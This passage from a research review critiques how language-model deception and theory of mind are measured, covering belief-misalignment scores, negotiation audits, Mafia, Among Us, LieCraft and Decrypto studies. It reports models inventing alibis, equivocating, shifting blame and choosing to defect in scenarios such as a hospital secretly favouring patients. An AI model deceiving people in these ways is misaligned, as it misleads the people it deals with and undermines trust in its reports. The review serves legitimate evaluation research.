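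The measure also has some odd consequences. If the buyer had begun by thinking there was no garage, the first message would have corrected one error and the second would have created another. The total error would be 1 at the start and 1 at the end, for a score of 0, even though the seller had still misled the buyer about the backyard. The score also shrinks as conversations get longer, so a seller who took ten messages to create one false belief would score 0.1. If Anne keeps Sally searching the basket, Anne scores 0 because Sally's belief was already false, although Anne has deceived her under Carson's definition.

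Abdulhai and colleagues had models play both sides of four tasks: a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two players divide up books, hats and balls. Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.609 for a count of false statements and 0.738 for a measure of how much the listener's beliefs changed in any direction. With 60 dialogues, the true value behind the 0.788 could plausibly lie between about 0.67 and 0.87, so belief misalignment's advantage over the belief-change measure may not be real.

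The raters judged how deceptive the speaker seemed and didn't report beliefs of their own, so their ratings can't confirm that the model estimated the listener's beliefs correctly. One example in the paper suggests that it sometimes didn't. A charity worker talks at length about plans for a community kitchen and avoids mentioning that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. The dialogue scores 0.25, which Abdulhai and colleagues attribute to this omission. But according to the model's estimates, the donor already believed that the charity had helped 100 children, so that belief adds nothing to the score. The whole 0.25 comes from two other estimated changes. The donor comes to believe that the charity has high administrative costs, and stops believing in the kitchen that the worker keeps describing. Neither change seems likely. Asking the listener directly, as some studies of group games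 do, would be a useful check.

The published averages are also easy to misread because they are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Raw scores on the house task generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear over that range, no change in belief would score about 0.67, and the task's average of 0.42 would mean buyers typically ended up better informed.

Instructions to lie or tell the truth had inconsistent effects. On the house task, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.68 by default, 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training may override the instruction to lie and that models told to be truthful may overcompensate with caveats. I think errors in estimating the listener's beliefs are at least as likely an explanation.

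Abdulhai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the house task, rewarding it for lowering belief misalignment over whole conversations. Its misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for Meta's standard instruction-tuned version. Its task score was also lower, at 0.40 against 0.53, so training for honesty may have hurt its performance. The larger problem is that the researchers used the same measure to train and grade the model. It may have become more honest, or it may have learned to write messages that lead to favourable estimates of the listener's beliefs. Conversations with real buyers could show which happened.

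### An audit of 160 negotiations

Hidden facts are easier to score in a negotiation because the researcher can give each side exact preferences. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind or Message?* with negotiations over job offers and supply contracts. Each negotiation covers five issues with five settings each, so there are 3,125 possible packages. Each side has a private table that divides 100 points among the issues.

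Two of the issues each matter more to one side than to the other, so both sides can gain by trading them. If a job candidate cares most about working from home and the employer cares most about the start date, both do better when each gets its way on the issue it cares about most than when they split both issues down the middle. On another issue, both sides want the same setting and only have to notice that they agree. A deal is efficient if no other package would make one side better off without making the other worse off, which a program can check by going through all the packages.

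Models from two families negotiated each of 40 scenarios four times. The researchers swapped which model played which side, and either told the models to be honest about their priorities or allowed them to misrepresent those priorities. All five authors list their affiliation as DailyAdvance. The study tested only two model families, so the results may not hold for others.

The negotiators reached agreement 96.2% of the time, but only 0.7% of the deals were efficient. To see how bad this is, Li and colleagues calculated what would happen if the two sides picked at random from the packages they would both accept:

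| | Models' deals | Random acceptable package |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Best setting on the issue where both sides agree | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| Available joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |

The 0.7% figure is somewhat unfair to the models, because it counts a deal one small step from efficient as a failure. The lost value is a better summary, and on that measure the models did slightly better than random. Their chance-level performance on the shared issue is harder to excuse, because they could have gained there without giving anything up. People also tend to assume that their interests conflict when they don't, but Li and colleagues didn't test people on these scenarios.

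### The effect of the reader's own payoffs

After the negotiations, Li and colleagues used the frozen transcripts for 2,880 probes, in which a model read a transcript and reported what it thought one of the negotiators wanted. Each of the 320 negotiating seats had nine versions of the probe, which kept the partner's offers the same and changed one other thing. In the basic version, the model answered as the negotiator in that seat. It named the partner's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its average stated confidence was nearly the same when it was right (0.537) as when it was wrong (0.520).

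The most informative probes changed the payoff table of the model reading the transcript. Giving a negotiator a new table would have made its earlier offers look strange, so Li and colleagues addressed the model as an outsider with a stake in similar deals. They gave it either the same table as the negotiator whose priorities it was trying to identify or one with opposing interests. The model's answer should have been the same in both versions because the transcript did not change.

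| Reader | Top priority correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Negotiator | 51.2 |
| Outsider | 53.8 |
| Outsider with matching payoffs | 66.6 |
| Outsider with opposed payoffs | 51.6 |

Accuracy differed by 15 points between the last two rows. Li and colleagues call this projection, meaning that the model attributes its own preferences to someone else. A simpler explanation is that the model copies numbers from its prompt. Under either explanation, a test in which the two parties want similar things will overstate how well a model infers the other party's preferences. A model with this weakness would be worst at deceiving targets whose priorities differ from its own.

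Changing the partner's tone from accommodating to assertive made a smaller difference, raising accuracy from 47.2% to 52.5%. Describing the partner as senior or junior did not affect accuracy on the top priority, but it slightly changed the reader's estimate of the worst deal the partner would accept.

Li and colleagues also asked the negotiator what its partner believed the negotiator's top priority was. The answers matched the partner's stated belief 72.5% of the time, even though such beliefs were right only 51.2% of the time. They conclude that the agents track the conversation better than they track the partner's mind. That may be true, but the same model answered every probe, so predicting the partner's belief meant predicting its own answer to the same transcript in the partner's role. The 72.5% match could mostly reflect the model agreeing with itself.

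### Negotiators compared with outside readers

In the audit, the negotiator did no better than the outsider. The outsider scored 2.5 points higher, with an uncertainty range from 5.3 points higher to 0.3 points lower. Li and colleagues conclude that negotiating a deal gives no advantage over reading someone else's transcript. If so, a recorded conversation may be enough to test how well a model understands a partner, and researchers could avoid running a live conversation for every model.

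The comparison is weaker than this suggests, because the "negotiator" was a model reading a finished transcript after being told that it had been one of the parties. Each negotiation paired two model families and a single model answered all the probes, so that model could have been the original negotiator in at most half the cases. It also had no access to any private reasoning from the negotiation. The experiment therefore compares two ways of prompting the same model, and it isn't surprising that they gave similar results.

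Even with the original negotiators, the comparison would leave out the main advantage of taking part, which is choosing what to ask. The outsider reads the answers to the negotiator's questions, so if the negotiator never asked what mattered most to the partner, both have to guess. We also don't know how much a perfect reader could have learned from these transcripts, so the 51.2% could reflect poor reading or poor questioning. A fairer comparison would let some models question the partner and give others a transcript of someone else's questioning, perhaps in an experiment with a single turn of negotiation.

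The audit also did not test whether a negotiator could change its partner's beliefs, because the probes came only after the last message. It therefore does not weaken the case for using live tests to measure deception.

Reading the partner accurately was also only weakly associated with better deals. Li and colleagues split the negotiations in half by how accurately the model had read the partner. Deals in the more accurate half lost 20.0% of the available value, compared with 21.3% in the other half. The more accurate half got the best setting on the shared issue in 26.7% of deals, compared with 18.8%. These are only associations, but they fit what Cosentino and colleagues found when they told a negotiator what its partner wanted.

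## Hidden-role games and what winning measures

In a hidden-role game, such as Mafia or Among Us, an informed minority tries to hide among an uninformed majority, and everyone talks before voting on whom to remove. Other players can contradict a liar, whereas a buyer negotiating with a seller hears only the seller's side. The rules determine who wins, so researchers don't need a model to judge the conversation.

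### One round of Mafia

Suppose six people play a game in which Anne and Ben are secretly mafia, Cara is the doctor, Dev is the detective, and Ella and Finn are ordinary villagers. Anne and Ben know each other's roles, and the other four know only their own.

1. At night, Anne and Ben privately agree to kill Ella. Cara chooses someone to protect and picks Finn. Dev checks one player's role and learns that Anne is mafia.
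2. In the morning, everyone learns that Ella is dead, and the five survivors talk in public. Dev says that he is the detective and that Anne is mafia. Anne replies that she is the real detective and that Dev is mafia.
3. Everyone votes. Anne and Ben vote against Dev, while Dev and Cara vote against Anne, so Finn's vote decides.

If Finn believes Anne, Dev leaves the game. Two mafia and two others remain, and the mafia win because they are no longer outnumbered. If Finn believes Dev, Anne leaves and Ben plays on alone against three people.

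Anne's reply to Dev has to work on several listeners at once. If she had claimed to be the doctor instead, Finn might have believed her, but Cara would have known that she was lying. Ben has to decide whether defending her will save them both or expose him too. Dev is also trying to persuade Finn of the opposite, whereas nobody was telling Sally to look in the box. If Anne survives, she will have to report another check the next day, and it has to fit what she has already said and how she has voted.

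### Win rates and TrueSkill

The simplest score is the win rate, but it is imprecise unless an agent plays a lot of games. If an agent wins a share *p* of *n* games, the 95% range extends about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) in each direction. For an agent that wins 25 games out of 50, that is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.14,

so its true win rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. Two agents with 50 games each would need win rates about 20 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant. The uncertainty is even greater when measuring deception, because each player is mafia in only a third of six-player games. With about 17 games as mafia, the range is 24 points in each direction.

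The win rate also depends on the role. For six hidden-role games, He and colleagues rated ten models separately on each side, using Elo ratings, in which higher is better. In Resistance, one of the games, hidden Spies sabotage missions. GPT-5-mini played best against the Spies, with a rating of 1,296, partly because it kept Spies off the teams it proposed. Qwen2.5-3B played worst against them, with 603. The two models were about equally good as Spies, the role that requires deception, at 1,076 and 1,050, but a combined rating would still put them far apart.

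Results also depend on the opponents' skill, which TrueSkill, a rating system from Microsoft, is designed to take into account. It represents each player's skill as a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation, which start at 25 and about 8.3. After a game, the winners' means rise and the losers' fall, by more if the result was surprising. With the standard settings, if one newcomer beats another, their means move to about 29.2 and 20.8. If a player rated 15 beat one rated 35, and both had the starting standard deviation, each mean would move by about 10 points. If the higher-rated player won instead, each would move by less than 1.

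TrueSkill can also handle teams, but it doesn't identify which member deserves the credit. An agent may lose because its partner revealed a hidden role. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes rewards in these games as delayed, stochastic and entangled with what other agents do.

### The MINDGAMES competition

*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, which is unrelated to the persuasion game of the same name. In the competition, 76 teams entered 944 agents, which played 29,571 games. Before the final stage, the organisers froze the entries and reset the ratings. The four games differed greatly in how often agents made invalid moves:

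| Game | What players do | Final-stage games | Games with an error | What happens after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, three players | chat, then cooperate with or betray each opponent | 1,012 | 0% | the move becomes "cooperate" |
| Colonel Blotto | secretly divide troops among battlefields | 1,491 | 8.5% | two in a row lose the game |
| Codenames | guess words from a teammate's one-word clues | 879 | 38.6% | an illegal clue ends the game |
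| Secret Mafia | the game described above | 882 | 50.3% | two invalid votes in a row remove the player |

In Secret Mafia, the software silently corrected invalid moves by the doctor or detective. Most errors were malformed or illegal moves, and 45 were attempts to protect a dead player.

An agent could win because other players made errors. If the agent is mafia and a villager drops out after two invalid votes, the agent is closer to winning without having persuaded anyone. The top agent among the small models, from the team RLGaming, made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but other players made errors in 129 of them and ended 61 games that way. Those 61 games lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the normal 8 to 12, so there was little time for deception.

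*MINDGAMES* concludes that the Secret Mafia ranking mainly measured how well agents survived other agents' mistakes. This clearly accounts for a large part of the ranking, but it explains the bottom better than the top. The fifth-placed small-model agent made errors in 111 of its 132 games, and with only seven ranked agents for six seats, it probably took part in most of the games. Other players made errors in about 99% of each top-four agent's games, so exposure to errors can't explain why those agents' win rates ranged from 46% to 73%. The third-placed agent made no errors and still won less than half its games. Some of the difference among the top four may be skill, though nearly half of their games ended early because of another player's error.

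The ratings are also hard to compare. In the division with no limit on model size, team CerebrAI's agent won 82% of its games (41 of 50) and had a TrueSkill rating of 7.8. The third-placed agent in the small-model division won only 46% of its games but was rated 18.4, because the two divisions had different pools of opponents. Even within CerebrAI's division, the top agent won 43 of 52 games, almost the same rate, but was rated 13.9. With only 50 games played, CerebrAI's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 90%.

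The organisers suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a ranking no longer measures strategy when more than about 30% of games contain an error and the typical broken-off game ends before half its expected length. They consider the Colonel Blotto and Prisoner's Dilemma rankings fairly easy to interpret, while the Codenames ranking mixes strategy with following the rules. The Prisoner's Dilemma's error-free record is partly due to the software, which turned every invalid move into a valid one. Colonel Blotto, however, involves no conversation, and Secret Mafia, the closest of the four games to deceiving someone in conversation, has the least trustworthy ranking.

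This problem may shrink as models improve. One team reported no invalid moves in its own tests with GPT-5-mini. The organisers have also released a fixed set of four reliable Secret Mafia opponents, and a new agent plays 96 games against them.

### Winning without reading minds

A game without errors can still be a poor test of theory of mind. In *Triadic Werewolf*, Mittal (2026) had GPT-4.1 play every role in Werewolf, a version of Mafia. The villagers won all 11 games. Mittal then replaced one villager with a Jester, who wins if the others vote the Jester out, and the villagers' win rate fell to 35%. Villagers in the ordinary game can do well by voting for whoever looks most suspicious, without considering what that player wants, but voting this way can lose the game when one of the players is a Jester.

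Eleven games is a small sample, but the drop is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The perfect record also depends as much on the werewolves' play as on the villagers', since GPT-4.1 played both. With the Jester present, its werewolves often helped vote the Jester out on the first day and so lost immediately, even though their instructions included a warning about this.

Liars can also win by means other than talking. In Among Us, crewmates carry out tasks around a map while impostors try to kill them unseen, and players meet to discuss and vote. For *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a 3D version in which agents see and move around. Non-verbal camouflage, such as pretending to do tasks, most distinguished the winning models. This is deception, but it is weak evidence about whether a model could mislead someone in a chat window.

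Ahn and colleagues also kept the model fixed and changed its memory, planning and prompts, which altered how often impostors won. When impostors could see only what was in front of them, they killed nobody in ten games. In Secret Mafia, one team raised its win rate from 15% to 70% in its own tests by having one agent assess the other players and a second choose what to say. A win rate therefore depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself.

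### What impostors say

Milkowski and Weninger (2026) studied the conversations themselves in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*. They ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crewmates and impostors. Meta's Llama 3.2 played every role, and Google's Gemini classified the deceptive statements.

Of these statements, 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language, such as a player saying they were near a room but didn't really see what happened. Only 2.2% were falsehoods and 0.7% were concealment. Gemini couldn't classify the rest. None of the three types predicted who won. Crewmates did better when there were fewer impostors and when they voted more players out, but the amount they talked made almost no difference.

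Lying may still help. Falsehoods were so rare that the study had little chance of detecting their effect, and it tested only one model, released in 2024. Ahn and colleagues found that some of their best impostors relied heavily on false statements, a category that includes invented alibis and accusations against others.

It is also uncertain whether Llama 3.2 was being strategically evasive. Equivocation was the most common label in both roles, and crewmates had much less reason to mislead anyone, so some of it may be how the model normally talks. Milkowski and Weninger also found more equivocation in games with more ejections, and interpret this as a response to suspicion. But every ejection requires a meeting, and more meetings mean more statements of every kind. The categories are also fuzzy. Two people agreed on the type of deception for only 73% of a sample of 50 statements, while Gemini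 agreed with people on 86%.

### LieCraft

Most hidden-role games assign someone to be the liar, but in *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) players choose their own roles. Each game has five players and three missions. Before each mission, every player secretly decides whether to cooperate or defect, and defectors learn who the other defectors are.

In each of up to five rounds, players pass around a hand of cards, and each secretly plays one that helps or harms the mission. They then see all the played cards, without knowing who played which, and discuss them. At the end of the mission, the cooperators vote on whom to accuse. Defectors earn a bonus if enough harmful cards were played and the cooperators accuse no defectors. Defectors can blame the harmful cards on bad luck, because five cooperators playing as well as possible would still play three harmful cards, enough for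 a lone defector's bonus, in about 9% of missions.

Olson and colleagues put these rules into ten stories. In one, a hospital can secretly favour some patients, and in another, an insurer can deny claims for profit. Twelve models played over 1,000 games. The table shows how often five of them chose to cooperate in some of the stories, in per cent, with each model's average over all ten and its TrueSkill rating:

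| Model | Fantasy | Insurance | Hospital | Policing | Average | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 71 | 99 | 97 | 86 | 88 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 12 | 95 | 79 | 87 | 78 | 27.2 |
| Gemma3-27B | 85 | 100 | 36 | 12 | 53 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 | 23 | 29 | 22 | 20 | 21.8 |

Claude's results only weakly support Olson and colleagues' conclusion that all the models are willing to act unethically. Nearly all its defections came in the fantasy story and in a crime story that reverses the usual roles, where cooperating means completing the crime and defecting means siding with undercover police.

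Claude's top rating doesn't show that it was the best deceiver, because it cooperated 95% of the time and so earned most of the rating honestly. It won nearly half the games in which it defected, but the models chose when to defect, so that figure may partly reflect good timing.

Models that were more willing to deceive weren't generally better at it. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected most often but had one of the lowest ratings. Olson and colleagues also tested open models modified to remove their tendency to refuse requests. The modified versions of Gemma and DeepSeek defected much more often, but the modified models overall were generally worse at achieving their goals.

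As in the Among Us study, outright lies were uncommon. GPT-4o classified the models' successful deceptive statements, and falsehoods made up at most 9% of each model's total. Most models relied on influencing the discussion, while both Gemma models relied entirely on shifting the blame.

### Playing a liar and being one

The best argument for these games is that they have clear outcomes without a fixed answer key. The experimenter knows who the mafia are and doesn't have to guess whether a player had something to hide. Kelly (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, adds in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that games get harder as the competition improves, and that Werewolf can test a model's ability to deceive without real-world stakes. On Game Arena, Google's public platform for such contests, every model plays every other many times. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI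 intelligence* says this makes the rankings statistically robust. Repeated play reduces the role of luck, but it can't rule out shortcuts such as voting for whoever looks suspicious.

A model could still rely on memorisation even though these games have no answer key. Olson and colleagues note that strategy guides for the familiar games are widely available online, so a model could have learned when to claim to be the detective without working out what Finn would believe. They invented LieCraft partly to avoid this problem.

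Their other worry is that these games take place inside what game designers call the "magic circle", where normal social rules don't apply. Bluffing at Mafia doesn't make someone a dishonest person, and a model told that it is mafia may also just be playing its part. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of models' speech in Chinese Werewolf, acknowledges that the earlier research its measures are based on doesn't validate them as measures of deception by language models.

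This is a serious objection to using games to predict whether a model would deceive for its own ends. LieCraft answers it only partly. Its players choose whether to deceive, but the rules still offer points for doing so, and the choice depended heavily on the story. Qwen2.5 cooperated far more in the realistic stories than in the fantasy one, while Gemma3-27B cooperated less in most of the realistic stories. Neither model's behaviour in one story would have been a good predictor of its behaviour in another, let alone in a real hospital.

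The objection is much weaker when the question is whether a model *could* deceive someone. If Anne talks Finn into voting out the detective, she has shown some skill at persuasion, whatever her motive. Games may understate this skill, because several MINDGAMES teams found their models reluctant to lie outright as mafia. Finn also knows that two of the players are mafia, so he should be warier than someone who has no reason to expect deception. But in these studies Finn is usually another model, which may be easier to fool than a person.

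A vote is also an unreliable sign of belief. Finn might vote against Dev because he believes Anne, or because he wants to side with the likely winners. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) calls Werewolf a "high-noise testbed" and focuses on what agents believe about hidden roles rather than on who wins. Other tests, such as AmongUs-X, also measure beliefs during play.

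## Measuring beliefs inside group games

An experimenter can ask Finn whether he believed Anne, since his vote doesn't show it. In belief elicitation, players say at set points in a game how likely they think something is. Mirakhor added belief elicitation to a text version of Among Us in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. In the resulting test, AmongUs-X, 21 models played 8,718 games and reported their suspicions before and after every discussion.

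### Asking players whom they suspect

When a player finds a body or calls a meeting, the software asks each living player, before any discussion, for the probability that each other player is an impostor and for the vote it expects to cast. The players then share what they saw, cross-examine one another and make closing statements, and the software repeats its questions just before the vote. Nobody moves or kills between the two sets of answers, so apart from some randomness in the models' replies, any change comes from the discussion.

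Suppose Anne, the only impostor, has killed Ella. Cara, Dev and Finn are left, and their suspicion of Anne changes as follows:

| Listener | Before | After | Fall in suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Dev | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.40 |
| Finn | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Deceptive efficacy is the average fall in the crewmates' suspicion of the impostor. If crewmate *j*'s suspicion is *b*ⱼ before the discussion and *a*ⱼ after it, and there are *k* crewmates, it is

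[(*b*₁ − *a*₁) + … + (*b*ₖ − *a*ₖ)] / *k*.

Anne's score is (0.10 − 0.40 + 0.10)/3, or about −0.07. She made two of her three listeners less suspicious and will survive if those two vote for someone else, but Dev's near certainty makes the average negative.

To measure detection, Mirakhor compares each player's beliefs with the true roles. If *p*ⱼ is the probability Finn gives for player *j*, *y*ⱼ is 1 for an impostor and 0 for a crewmate, and there are *m* other players, Finn's mean squared error is

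[(*p*₁ − *y*₁)² + … + (*p*ₘ − *y*ₘ)²] / *m*.

If Finn ends with 0.30 for Anne, 0.10 for Cara and 0.60 for Dev, his error is (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.36)/3, or about 0.29. Mirakhor subtracts the error from 1 so that higher scores are better, which gives Finn a detection score of 0.71. If he had ignored the game and given each of the three a probability of one third, he would have scored 0.78.

### What the ratings track

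In each of 6,798 cross-play games, one model controlled the crewmates and another controlled the impostors. Mirakhor rated 20 models separately in each role, based on how often they won. The crewmate ratings correlated at +0.81 with detection, but the impostor ratings correlated at only +0.22 with deceptive efficacy. The impostor ratings correlated more strongly, at +0.47, with a measure that combines surviving and killing.

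The other 1,920 games were self-play, and in these the average discussion made crewmates more suspicious of the impostor for all 21 models. Their deceptive efficacy ranged from −0.167 to −0.005. Larger open models were better detectors than smaller ones, but not better deceivers:

| Open models, by number of parameters | Detection | Deceptive efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 billion | 0.797 | −0.050 |
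| 8 billion | 0.788 | −0.031 |
| 26–70 billion | 0.831 | −0.099 |

Mirakhor concludes that the ratings do not measure deception at all, and that impostors win by killing efficiently and staying alive, "without ever successfully deceiving anyone". If that is right, an impostor's win rate is almost useless as a measure of deception. The data support the weaker conclusion that nobody has shown win rate to be a good measure of deception.

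### How much 20 models can show

With 20 models, the 95% range around the 0.22 correlation for deception runs from about −0.25 to 0.60. Mirakhor gives a narrower range, −0.10 to 0.42, by resampling games and meetings. That method keeps the same 20 models, so it leaves out the uncertainty about how other models would have behaved. The range around the 0.47 correlation for survival and kills is about 0.03 to 0.76, which overlaps heavily with the range for deception. Survival and kills also have an advantage because impostors win mainly by killing crewmates until crewmates no longer outnumber them, so counting kills partly measures winning.

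The contrast between the two roles shrinks under rating systems that allow for the strength of the opposition. Mirakhor tried TrueSkill and the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each player's strength from the record of who beat whom:

| Correlation of ratings with | Win rate | Bradley–Terry | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewmates' detection | +0.81 | +0.44 | +0.48 |
| Impostors' deceptive efficacy | +0.22 | +0.19 | +0.17 |
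| Impostors' survival and kills | +0.47 | +0.56 | +0.49 |

With 20 models, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to pass the usual significance test, so the link with detection is only just significant under Bradley–Terry. The adjustment for opponents matters because the models faced very different ones. The games covered only 74 of the 380 possible pairings of crewmate and impostor models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 played only against the version of itself that reasons before answering.

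The results also vary with the number of players. Mirakhor reports that survival predicts impostor ratings better than deception does in all four game set-ups. But in the two set-ups with a single impostor, deceptive efficacy correlated with the ratings at +0.36 and +0.48, slightly above the +0.35 and +0.40 for survival and kills. In one of the set-ups with two impostors, that correlation was only +0.07.

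In self-play, deceptive efficacy correlated at +0.65 with the impostor win rate, although Mirakhor describes the relationship as essentially flat. This correlation doesn't show that the win rate measures deception, because a model that is bad at detecting impostors is easy for its own impostor to fool and beat. After controlling for detection scores, the correlation falls to about 0.16.

The same problem affects the comparison of model sizes, because a large model playing the impostor in self-play had to deceive other large models. Gemma-4-31B had the worst deceptive efficacy in self-play, where its listeners were copies of itself and it was one of the best detectors. It improved more than any other model when it faced different listeners. Cross-play is better evidence, and Mirakhor found no improvement with size there either, but the uneven pairings make it hard to be sure.

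Scores bunched near the bottom of a scale can also weaken a correlation. The lack of strong deceivers is a more serious problem here than measurement noise. If no model can talk its way out of suspicion, differences in talking ability will have little effect on who wins, though they might matter among models that can. Noise is probably not the main problem, because the self-play scores differ by much more than chance would produce with a few hundred meetings per model.

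### Suspicion that would have risen anyway

An impostor can deceive another player and still get a negative score. Suppose Dev saw Anne beside the body, and his testimony alone would have raised Finn's suspicion of her from 0.40 to 0.80. If Anne's alibi keeps it down to 0.50, her score for Finn is −0.10, even though he would have suspected her much more without it.

We should expect some rise whenever crewmates have useful information to share, because a rational listener who receives relevant evidence will, on average, become more confident of the truth. Deceptive efficacy therefore combines the effect of the impostor's words with the effect of everyone else's. Mirakhor could separate the two by replaying the same meetings with the impostor silent, which would test for deception in Chisholm and Feehan's sense.

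The averages also hide successful deceptions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged −0.005 over 311 measurements, with a standard deviation of 0.150. If its scores were spread fairly evenly around the average, suspicion fell in nearly half of the measurements.

### Prepared lies and marked contradictions

AmongUs-X supplies much of the deception itself. After a kill, the software picks a room, not next to the scene, where the impostor could claim to have been doing a task. Before each meeting, it offers the impostor three stories to choose from: a safe alibi, an accusation against a particular crewmate, or a false sighting of the victim alive. It also rejects speeches in which an impostor gives itself away or claims something impossible, and makes the model try again.

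These aids solve a problem in the original game, where impostors sometimes confessed to murder. With the speech check, 54.6% of impostors' statements contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 17.8% without it. But if every impostor has a workable lie, the test can't measure how well a model invents one, so the scores may miss much of what distinguishes a good liar from a bad one.

The software also helps listeners by comparing claims about who was where with its records, and it can add "LIE DETECTED" or "CONFIRMED" to a listener's instructions. If it uses the full record, it will expose even a perfectly delivered false alibi. If it uses only what that listener saw, the listener doesn't have to remember it. Either way, this makes lying harder for impostors than it would be with people, who would have to notice the contradiction themselves. But people might be harder to fool for other reasons,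 and no people took part.

### How accurate the stated beliefs are

A model's report is only useful if it reflects what the model believes. Mirakhor tests this by checking calibration. When well-calibrated players give a 0.7 probability that a suspect is an impostor, they should be right about 70% of the time. The check sorts predictions into 15 groups by stated probability, compares each group's average prediction with how often the suspects were impostors, and averages the gaps. The average gap was 0.9 percentage points in cross-play and 10.6 in self-play.

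Mirakhor attributes the larger gap to smaller samples in self-play. But that gap comes from more than 78,000 predictions, far too many for chance to explain an error of this size. The make-up of the data is a likelier explanation:

| | Self-play, open models | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions per game | 60 | 623 |
| Share that concern an actual impostor | 29% | about 2% |
| Predictions per game about an actual impostor | 17 | about 15 |

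A share of 2% shouldn't be possible, because in all four set-ups at least one in five of the players a crewmate could suspect is an impostor. The number of predictions about impostors looks normal, so the cross-play data seem to contain hundreds of extra entries per game about innocent players. A model that predicted a probability near zero for all of these would look well calibrated even if its judgments about real suspects were poor. The self-play figure is therefore safer to use. It ranged from 0.017 for GPT-5.4 Mini to 0.182 for Llama-3.1-8B.

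For the open models, Mirakhor also measured belief by asking whether a particular player was the impostor and comparing the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" as its next word. In self-play these probabilities correlated at only 0.34 with the stated ones, and were less accurate, with an average gap of 0.273. Using them instead changed the correlations with ratings by at most 0.04, so the main results don't depend on the choice of measure.

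A ten-point error matters less for deceptive efficacy than for detection. Subtracting one report from the other removes the error if Finn always overstates his suspicion by the same amount, but not if discussion makes him overconfident.

Mirakhor also describes detection as solved, but the scores look less impressive beside those of a player who gives everyone the same probability, equal to the share of impostors:

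| Set-up | Crewmates' wins (%) | Detection | Detection with equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 crewmates, 1 impostor | 93.5 | 0.871 | 0.82 |
| 5 crewmates, 1 impostor | 92.3 | 0.883 | 0.84 |
| 4 crewmates, 2 impostors | 45.6 | 0.749 | 0.77 |
| 5 crewmates, 2 impostors | 65.2 | 0.776 | 0.78 |

With two impostors, the models did no better than someone who hadn't watched the game. They may have learned something from the game but lost the benefit by being overconfident, since their calibration was also worse in these games. But these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that impostors never left anyone with false beliefs.

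### Separating reading from influence

Deceiving people well depends on both reading them and influencing them. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* uses separate tasks for these two abilities in Werewolf and Avalon. In the reading tasks, a model infers hidden roles from the public conversation and its own private information. In the influence tasks, it must write messages that change later votes or decisions about teams.

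Avalon suits this division because its players both argue about loyalty and repeatedly choose teams. In the five-player version used in *AVCORP* (2026), three Good players try to identify two Evil ones, who know everybody's side. The first side to win three quests wins the game. Because an Evil player already knows who is Evil, it must instead work out whom the Good players suspect. A model that scores well at inferring roles may still be bad at inferring suspicions.

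### A code word for one listener and not another

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses the board game Decrypto to test whether a speaker can predict what two listeners will understand. The listeners act on their beliefs, so the test doesn't need to ask for probabilities.

Alice and Bob share four numbered secret words, for example star, jazz, thunder and plane. A turn works as follows.

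1. Alice draws a code of three different digits from 1 to 4, such as 2-3-4, and gives a public hint for each digit. She might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff".
2. Bob, who knows the words, and Eve, who doesn't, each guess the code.
3. Everyone learns the code and both guesses.

Alice and Bob lose if Bob is wrong twice or Eve is right twice, and win if they survive eight turns. At first Eve has only a 1 in 24 chance of guessing correctly. But once "lightning" and "Zeus" have been hints for 3, she will probably recognise another hint about storms.

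Alice must choose hints that are clear to Bob and obscure to Eve. Anne faces a similar problem when she has to convince Finn in front of Dev, but Alice only has to keep Eve from learning something, not give her a false belief. Bob can do better by considering what Alice thinks Eve knows, which is a second-order belief.

Lupu and colleagues tried to make everything in their game easy except the theory of mind. Players don't have to do arithmetic or keep track of people moving between rooms. Even Llama 3.1-8B understood the rules, but much stronger models still played badly. Unlike in Secret Mafia, an inability to follow the rules therefore can't explain most of the failures.

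The models did worse on important measures than both people and simple programs that choose hints from tables of word associations. The human comparison covers only ten games, all with the same Llama model playing Eve. The programs' results also show why success in self-play can be misleading. When Alice and Bob used the same table, they could exchange obscure hints and still understand each other perfectly, but when their tables differed, most games ended in misunderstanding once Alice could choose from more than 128 hints per word. Two copies of a language model also share their associations, so they may understand each other without either reasoning about what the other knows.

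### Why reasoning models did worse

Lupu and colleagues built two classic psychology experiments into the game. One is the Smarties task, which Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington used with children. A child sees a box of Smarties and learns that it contains pencils. The child then says what they thought was inside before it was opened, and what another child would think.

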